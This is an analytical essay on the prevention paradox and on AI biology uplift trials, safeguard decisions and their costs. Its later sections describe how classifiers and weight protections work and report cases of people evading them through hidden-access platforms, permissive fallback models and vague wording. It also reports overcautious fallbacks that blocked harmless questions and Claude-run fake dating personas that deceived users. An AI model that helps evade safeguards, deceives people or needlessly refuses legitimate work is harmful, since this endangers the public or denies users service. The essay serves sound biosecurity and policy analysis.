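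None of this research tests how people react to a warning that prevented what it predicted. Sheltering from a tornado does not stop the tornado, so people eventually find out whether it came. After a successful vaccination campaign, they may never find out whether there would have been an outbreak without it. The studies are good evidence about how people react when a warning was wrong, or when it was justified but the event happened not to occur. They are only indirect evidence about how people react when precautions prevent the event.

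### How many alleged false alarms were real ones

If most warnings about health and the environment were false, the public would be right to discount them, and a quiet outcome would usually mean that the threat had been exaggerated. To find out how common false alarms are, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for cases that critics had cited as needless regulation, and found 88. They counted a case as a false alarm only if the government had taken a precaution against a suspected risk and later evidence showed that the precaution was unnecessary.

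They accepted four of the 88 cases: the 1976 swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and measures against a corn disease that had ruined about 15% of the American crop in 1970 and that officials feared would return the next year. Of the other 84, some had turned out to be real risks. In others, the science was still unsettled, or the government had never regulated the supposed danger. Some critics had defined the risk too narrowly, for example by considering only one kind of harm. In the remaining cases, the precaution had replaced one risk with another.

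The people who compile such lists presumably chose the most persuasive examples they could find. If only about 5% of those hold up, there is reason to doubt the usual anecdotes about overregulation.

But the 88 cases are a sample of critics' complaints, not of warnings, so 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings are false. Critics tend to write about famous controversies, and their books may omit minor scares that led to pointless rules and then faded away.

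The criteria also keep the number of false alarms low. Showing that something is harmless is much harder than showing that it is dangerous, so a mistaken precaution can stay in the "unsettled" group for decades. The criteria leave out alarms that governments ignored, which makes sense in a study of regulation, but those may include many of the weakest warnings. They also exclude cases where the risk was real but so small that the precaution cost far more than it saved, which most critics would reasonably call false alarms. Hansen and Tickner favour precautionary regulation, and someone who opposes it could probably sort the same cases and find many more than four false alarms.

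The measured rate of false alarms depends heavily on how they are counted. The National Weather Service checks every tornado warning against what happened, and about 75% are false alarms. Nobody keeps such a record for warnings about chemicals or epidemics. Even when a tornado does come, it misses most of the homes in the warned area. Sheltering is still sensible, because it takes only a few minutes and could save a life. The false-alarm rate is little help in deciding whether to heed a warning unless one also knows how burdensome the precaution is and how much harm it might prevent.

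### Threats that give little feedback

Nearly all the field evidence comes from weather that returns every year. People in tornado country hear many warnings and see some of them come true. People may hear only one warning about a rare threat in their lifetime, and they can learn very little from quiet years, whether or not anybody took precautions.

Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. After ten years with no precautions and no catastrophe, their confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to about 48%. After a hundred such years, it should still be about 29%. If people overreact to results as much as the experiments on outcome bias suggest, they will abandon precautions against rare threats long before the evidence justifies it.

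Slow threats pose a different problem, because the people who take precautions may not live to see the benefit. *Learn or react*, a laboratory study of preventive health, gives a reason to expect support for precautions to decline. In its model, fewer and fewer people use a preventive measure over time, whatever they believed about it at the start. This is probably because a person who gives up on the measure after one disappointment also stops collecting evidence about it.

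Deliberate threats are the hardest to judge. A person who considers an attack and gives up usually leaves no evidence, whereas a hurricane that turns away can be tracked on a weather map. Precautions may also send an attacker to an easier target, so if a comparison group is attacked, that may be partly because others were better protected. Officials who have evidence of a foiled attempt often keep it secret to avoid helping the next attacker.

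When people have little evidence about what would have happened, they tend to rely on what they already believe. *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (Effron, 2024) gives the example of Americans asked how the pandemic would have gone if Trump had won the 2020 election. Republicans tended to agree that things would have been much better and Democrats that they would have been much worse, and nobody could prove either group wrong.

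Telling people to think harder about what might have happened does not reliably correct their judgment. *COVID-19 death toll predictions show that triggering counterfactual thinking deteriorates judgmental performance* analyses 6,731 forecasts of American deaths that participants made for money over 377 days. Participants who first thought about measures that could have changed the death toll made more biased predictions than those who did not.

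Letting people see prevention work is a more promising approach. In the laboratory game, players paid more after they saw their payments prevent a loss. For a deliberate threat, an organisation might publish the number of serious attempts that its precaution stopped. But the organisation has an interest in reporting a large number, and many of the blocked attempts would have failed anyway. The figure would be much more useful if outsiders checked a sample of the attempts and the organisation defined "serious" beforehand.

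## What trials of AI help with biology have measured

Researchers can test whether AI models would make an attack easier before one happens. They can give a model to some people, leave others with only the internet, and set both groups the same task. The difference between the groups' results shows the model's uplift, the extra ability a person gains from it compared with the internet and other existing resources. Some trials in biology have found little uplift and others have found more, though people often say that such trials have found little.

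Exam-style tests had suggested that the uplift would be large. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But a model that answers such questions well may still help a beginner in a laboratory very little, because much of the work there depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice.

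The belief that AI provides little uplift comes largely from two 2024 studies. RAND, an American research institute, had small teams plan biological attacks on paper, and OpenAI gave written tasks to 100 students and experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Both tested models from 2023. The models sometimes refused to answer RAND's participants, which may have lowered the participants' scores, while OpenAI supplied a research version with weaker safeguards.

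### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of practical laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

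Participants had up to 156 hours over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods to use and which materials to request. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and everyone had four hours of training in using such models. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

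The trial used three core tasks to represent building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

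| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest sign of a benefit was that the AI group succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%), but excluding people who dropped out makes the comparison less reliable.

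### How much the result rules out

Only nine people completed all the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have put either group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

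Suppose someone thought it equally likely that AI doubles novices' odds of success or has no effect. On learning only that the trial found no significant difference, they should lower their belief in doubling from 50% to about 40%. If they had instead thought tripling and no effect equally likely, they should lower their belief in tripling from 50% to about 22%. The actual counts slightly favoured the internet group, which justifies lowering both figures a little more. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect on novices and weak evidence against a moderate one.

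Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices could do a task without AI, about 14% could do it with AI, or 26% at the top of that interval. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

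They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who fail an early step cannot complete the later ones, so an early lead tends to persist. In a separate analysis, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Such progress could matter to someone with more than eight weeks to work.

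Participants had trouble getting good help from the models. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both the AI group and the internet group rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models had helped them less, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

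The pattern of failures does not fit the idea that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer people assembled DNA, partly because the models made mistakes in analysing sequences. Better models could correct such mistakes without anyone gaining manual skill, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools designed for biology already make fewer mistakes of this kind.

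Active Site made the trial easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials and letting people work on the tasks separately. But participants could not study at home and had little training in using AI, which made the trial harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current models could do.

### What forecasters had expected

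Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group consisted of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast for all three core tasks | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
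| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many AI users would succeed. But they also overestimated how many people would succeed without AI, and uplift depends on the comparison between the two groups. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, near the top of the range consistent with the trial's results. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, yet theirs imply a factor of about 1.3, close to the pooled estimate. Their main mistake was expecting the work to be much easier for beginners than it was.

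Most forecasters lowered their expectations after seeing the results. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues caution that AI models had been improving on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

A smaller laboratory study had results more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people using OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five using only the internet. The paper reports that after a second attempt the totals were four with o1 and three with the internet, but its description of the second attempts adds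 up to only two for the internet group. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. The study showed that such trials are feasible, but it was far too small to measure uplift.

### Larger effects on a computer

The results are very different when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models, while others had only the internet.

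Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of success rates. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a large effect, and the interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

Novices who used AI did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. On a test of practical virology, they scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without AI and 22% for experts without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so extra time may explain some of the novices' lead over them.

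In the one exception, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and people without AI did slightly better (58% against 53%). This suggests that much of AI's help elsewhere came from finding and sorting information. But this is only one set of problems, and Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of its instructions.

Several of the models were the same ones that Active Site's participants used, so newer AI cannot explain why the effect was so much larger. The type of work is a better explanation. A model can answer a written question almost by itself, and in this study models working alone often did better than novices using them, but in a laboratory someone still has to follow the instructions. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude in their review that AI mainly helps with digital tasks. They also cite the argument, from a later analysis, that trials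 like Active Site's understate the danger because people overrate the importance of tacit knowledge.

### Trained biologists planning on paper

In the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic describes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

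The 12 people using Mythos Preview produced significantly better protocols than the six who had only the internet. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. People using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, but they could spread the work over four days, while the later groups had three. Each group was small, so these results are only weak evidence of differences between the models.

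Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and even the best attempt had two critical failures. A plan with any critical failure will fail if someone follows it exactly. Trained biologists might correct the remaining mistakes as they worked, but a trial on paper cannot measure that. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures in five runs without a human partner, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone.

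In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged no plan to be both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's idea without any warning that it would not work.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports a similar trial with five teams of three. The teams said the model gave them moderate to high uplift at most stages, though less in acquiring and producing an agent. Graders found critical gaps in every plan. In a separate, benign exercise, Anthropic asked six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist did better than all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working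 days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but no team worked without AI, so nobody knows how large the advantage would have been on this task. With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if both kinds of team were equally good. The estimate of 72.5 days comes from graders' judgement rather than from timing a team without AI.

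### Two more trials with non-experts

The largest study of planning came from Amazon in July 2026. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some worked without AI, some used an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then used the model to revise it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped to write.

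Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological plans passed, and biology showed the least uplift of the four areas. A model that greatly helped beginners to start a plan but did little for those revising one would fail this test, so failing does not mean that the model was useless.

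Amazon then trained the model to resist the kinds of requests that had produced the radiological uplift, and updated its filters. When Gupta and colleagues tested it again, the uplift was below the threshold. Testing before and after a precaution gives some direct evidence of its effect, which observers usually lack when a predicted harm doesn't occur.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a much smaller trial of Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam users averaged 0.4 and the Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for most of the Kimi average.

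In the trial, most untrained people wrote very poor plans with either model. Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the trial cannot establish this because it had no group that used only the internet.

The high scorer also deserves more attention than an outlier would in a drug trial, where the average effect on patients is normally what matters. An attack needs only one capable person or group, so a model that doesn't help nine people but greatly helps the tenth could be dangerous. A trial with ten people in each group is too small to show whether the high scorer was unusually able, unusually good at using the model, or lucky.

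### Which trials had safeguards on

Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use of an AI model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or adding classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block such requests. A trial with safeguards off shows how much help the model could give without restrictions. With safeguards on, a low score may mean that the model knows little or that the safeguards worked.

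| Trial | People and task | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Teams planning on paper | On |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Students and experts, written tasks | Weakened |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Novices in a laboratory | Apparently on |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices in a laboratory | Classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices on computer tasks | On |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | PhD biologists planning on paper | Removed |
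| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Teams planning on paper | Mostly removed |
| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts planning on paper | Unclear |
| Reflection | Novices planning on paper | Unclear, probably on |

The models in the Active Site trial ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers cannot explain the low result. The models may still have had some training to refuse dangerous requests, but growing cells and producing a harmless virus are routine laboratory work. Like Chrysler's test of its clocks before 2000, the trial measured the danger with the main precaution missing. Safeguards therefore cannot be the only reason uplift looked low in this trial, which is the best laboratory evidence.

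The refusals make RAND's result more ambiguous and also complicate Reflection's comparison. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests and Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Some of the Kimi users' lead may therefore be due to their model refusing less often. Because people can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, a trial of a model that still refuses may also understate how much help someone could get from it.

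Zhang and colleagues found large uplift with safeguards on, and 89.6% of the AI users showed no sign of trouble with them. They take this as evidence that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But the tests mostly asked about legitimate laboratory methods, and the virology test deliberately left out explicitly hazardous material, so a safeguard that let these questions through may have been working as intended. The study gives good reason to doubt that the safeguards of 2025 kept novices from learning advanced biology, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would have blocked a request for help making a weapon.

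### Experts in the laboratory and newer models

Measured uplift was low for novices doing laboratory work with models from mid-2025, but it was substantial when novices worked on biology problems at a computer. PhD-level biologists wrote significantly better protocols with a 2026 model, though the protocols were still incomplete. Amazon found no material uplift in non-experts' biological plans, so the effect on planning seems to vary with the model, the task and the people using it.

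No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists in the laboratory. They may well gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions, notice wrong answers and put correct ones into practice. But they could also gain less, since they already know much of what the model could tell them. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Even a small gain could matter for someone already close to being able to do serious harm.

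There also seems to be no published laboratory trial of any 2026 model, even with novices. Active Site intends to repeat its study and has suggested including people with more training, such as PhD students. Reflection reported in November 2026 that its laboratory trials were at an early stage.

New models often come out before trials like these can finish. Participants in Active Site's trial finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, so participants could use it for only the last two weeks. In an essay published by METR, one of the trial's senior authors argues that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. A developer that wanted a full laboratory trial before deciding on safeguards would usually have to delay the model by many months or release it without knowing the result.

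## Safeguards adopted before the danger was shown

When their models still contained little knowledge of biology, AI developers already had to choose between waiting for evidence of danger and acting without it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly convincing paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this "staged release" gave OpenAI time between versions to study the risks and benefits.

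Within days of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic specialists in language processing had reacted mostly negatively. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract media attention. This was not the prevention paradox, because the critics doubted the warning before anyone could see whether harm would follow.

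OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but nobody had caught any doing so. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the largest version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

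"Overestimated" fits GPT-2 best of the three explanations of a quiet outcome. If withholding the model had averted serious misuse, that misuse should have appeared once anyone could download it, but no wave of harm followed. Larger language models had also been coming out since August. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, because machine-written text is hard to detect and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. But OpenAI had feared misuse on a scale people would probably have noticed.

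The general warning has proved more accurate. OpenAI predicted in 2019 that people would be more likely to misuse text generators once the output became more reliable and coherent. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Within two weeks the studio had used them to talk to at least 25,000 people, and it had told these people that everyone on the service was human.

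Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the GPT-2 decision on other grounds. He told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had also released a model in stages, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The objection seems fair, since OpenAI could have taken the same precaution with a quieter announcement.

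### Acting without proof in 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In 2025 one threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Any model that reached this threshold needed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The policy also required them, as Anthropic explained, if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold, so uncertainty alone could be a sufficient reason to act.

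In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4. It had not determined whether the model needed them, but "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Opus 4 had clearly outscored an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. These findings do not show that a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help, and Anthropic did not claim that they did.

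Anthropic also wanted practice, arguing, as Clark had in 2019, that developers should work out how to handle a dangerous model before they have one. It added that it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. That partly answers the kind of question Russell Alexander asked about swine flu vaccination in 1976, when he wanted to know what would make the government stop. But the announcement did not specify a test result that would lead Anthropic to remove the protections.

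OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs by itself. OpenAI classes a model as "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company treated ChatGPT agent as High as "a precautionary approach", although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this. In August, OpenAI used the same wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

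One OpenAI employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without such safeguards, even though nobody could be sure it was dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the decision. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends that other developers copy the practice of classifying a model as High without definitive evidence.

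Both companies said they were uncertain when they acted, whereas the 1976 swine flu warning came to sound more certain as it passed up through the government. Showing that the 2025 models gave novices little help would therefore not show that either company had made a false claim.

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The ASL-3 threshold, however, concerned people with only basic training, who could learn a great deal from a model that is useless to an expert. The statement therefore does not show that ASL-3 was unnecessary.

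### What the safeguards do

For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers that read users' messages and the model's answers, and stop an answer if it contains certain harmful information. Anthropic wrote rules dividing requests into those that are forbidden, those that come close to the danger but are permissible, and those that are clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic later said it had focused on biology because the potential consequences were so severe.

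Making a weapon involves many difficult steps, so Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to prevent long, repeated assistance, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up. It focused on "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past all of a model's protections, because someone who found one could ask for help at every step.

Other measures deal with what the classifiers miss. Slower programs check conversations afterwards and are more accurate because they have more time. Anthropic pays outsiders to report weaknesses, then retrains the classifiers on many variations of each one. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate work.

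ASL-3 also protects the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. One measure limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's computers. The weights are so large that copying them at that speed would take a long time, giving staff a chance to notice.

OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent were broadly similar. The model refused requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and other systems flagged suspicious requests for experts to review.

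Evidence about how well these safeguards work is mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in July 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of safe biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. About a third of the high-risk requests therefore got past the first barrier, though the refusal rate doesn't measure the effect of later measures such as account bans.

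Anthropic's classifiers also had a large gap in their coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the company's August 2026 risk report, that the classifiers did not run on conversations between Claude and Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Those conversations are a poor comparison group because contractors are not a random sample of the public. Still, any claim that the classifiers explain the absence of an attack in those eleven months has to account for the gap.

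### From "could not rule out" to "we judge"

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few experts whose knowledge a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The companies' wording changed over sixteen months.

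| Date | Model | The developer's position on biology |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Same as ChatGPT agent |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1, with CB-2 a much less clear judgement |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | "treating" all three versions as High |
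| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" |

The June entry comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the July 2026 entry from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's wording has changed less than Anthropic's, because a company can "treat" a model as dangerous without deciding whether it is.

The strongest statement is in the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026. The two are the same model, but Fable is for the general public, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. The summary defines CB-1 as meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon.

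The card's summary makes a firmer claim than the rest of the card supports. In the detailed section, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It adds that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models, which it had "conservatively treated" as CB-1. After presenting the automated tests, it concludes only that the model "may cross" the threshold.

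Mythos 5.1 did very well on some of those tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a test of practical virology questions it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. On a DNA design test, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because a high score may not mean that a design would work.

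Anthropic also asked specialists to plan catastrophes with the model and rate its help. On their scale, 0 means nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and 4 means insights that few experts could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the help would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third rated it 0.

None of this directly measures how much the model helps people with basic training, which is what CB-1 is about. The biologists and chemists who gave these ratings were experts, and the card describes no trial comparing novices who used Mythos 5.1 with novices who had only the internet. The positive judgement therefore depends a good deal on the earlier precaution. Anthropic had treated weaker models as CB-1 because it was unsure about them, and a stronger model could hardly be classified lower. That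 is a consistent way to set safeguards, but it can make a precaution look like a finding without anyone having run the decisive experiment.

The evidence that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is more direct. Testers found that it rarely had new ideas, made overoptimistic plans, and sometimes misrepresented published research in ways only someone who knew the field would catch. In a crop disease exercise like the one for Mythos 5, the teams with specialists slightly outscored the generalists this time, but there were again too few teams for the result to mean much. Seven of the nine participants who worked with Mythos 5.1 thought the task would have been impossible without it.

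Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2 but still restricted access to a wide range of research that could serve either medicine or weapons, as it had done for Mythos 5. In its September threat report, it explained that it could no longer assure anyone that its models would be of little use to sophisticated users, and that it was acting "out of an abundance of caution". It had applied the same reasoning to novices in May 2025.

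Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, though with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is consistent with the September card, which describes what the model could do without safeguards. Anthropic writes in the card that its safeguards make the risk from known weapons low, "but still not negligible". Taking the low rating as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary would be the mistake that the prevention paradox describes.

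Anthropic's page for the next version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, uses wording at least as strong. It describes the model's abilities in biology as advanced enough that people could misuse them to create dangerous weapons.

### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

The classifiers of 2025 blocked a narrow range of information, and Anthropic expected them to affect few legitimate users. The broader restrictions of 2026 were much more disruptive. When Fable 5 came out in June, any question that triggered a safeguard went to an older, less capable model, a switch Anthropic calls a "fallback". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* that Anthropic initially sent almost all biology questions to the older model and accepted many false positives. Users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped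 mid-task.

Outside testers encountered the same problem. Vals AI, which evaluates models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general test, mostly on science questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how the fallbacks complicated scoring, because some answers credited to Fable 5 came from a weaker model.

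In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that determine what the classifiers block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic expected most of the improvement to be in everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. It evidently thought it could do without most of the original blocks, only two months after introducing them.

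The 85% figure does not measure how much research the safeguards delayed. Many of the blocked questions came from people who were not researchers, and users still got an answer from the weaker model. The remaining blocks probably affect scientists more, because Fable 5 still restricts work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Those scientists can apply for vetted access to the Mythos version, but some will have to wait and others will not qualify. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the research lost or delayed.

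A narrower filter would still block some legitimate work, because medical research can involve dangerous germs and toxins. Making a live vaccine involves growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Safeguards against misuse by experts tend to block more legitimate work than safeguards against novices, because help for an expert can look exactly like ordinary science, while help for a novice who wants a known weapon often looks suspicious.

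### Five cases from Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report contains five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. In all five, people had evaded the company's ban on use from certain countries, and Anthropic says it banned their accounts.

The case with the most serious evasion began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The project involved making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful, with the work planned at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, but the operator was back within days. The platform then used more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would normally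 refuse, and Claude later helped edit some of the project's writing.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher had to use two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mainly clerical help.

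The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. One customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour, for a project on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers, on state-supported programmes, studied animal venoms and redesigned toxins, largely for medical purposes. One told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports.

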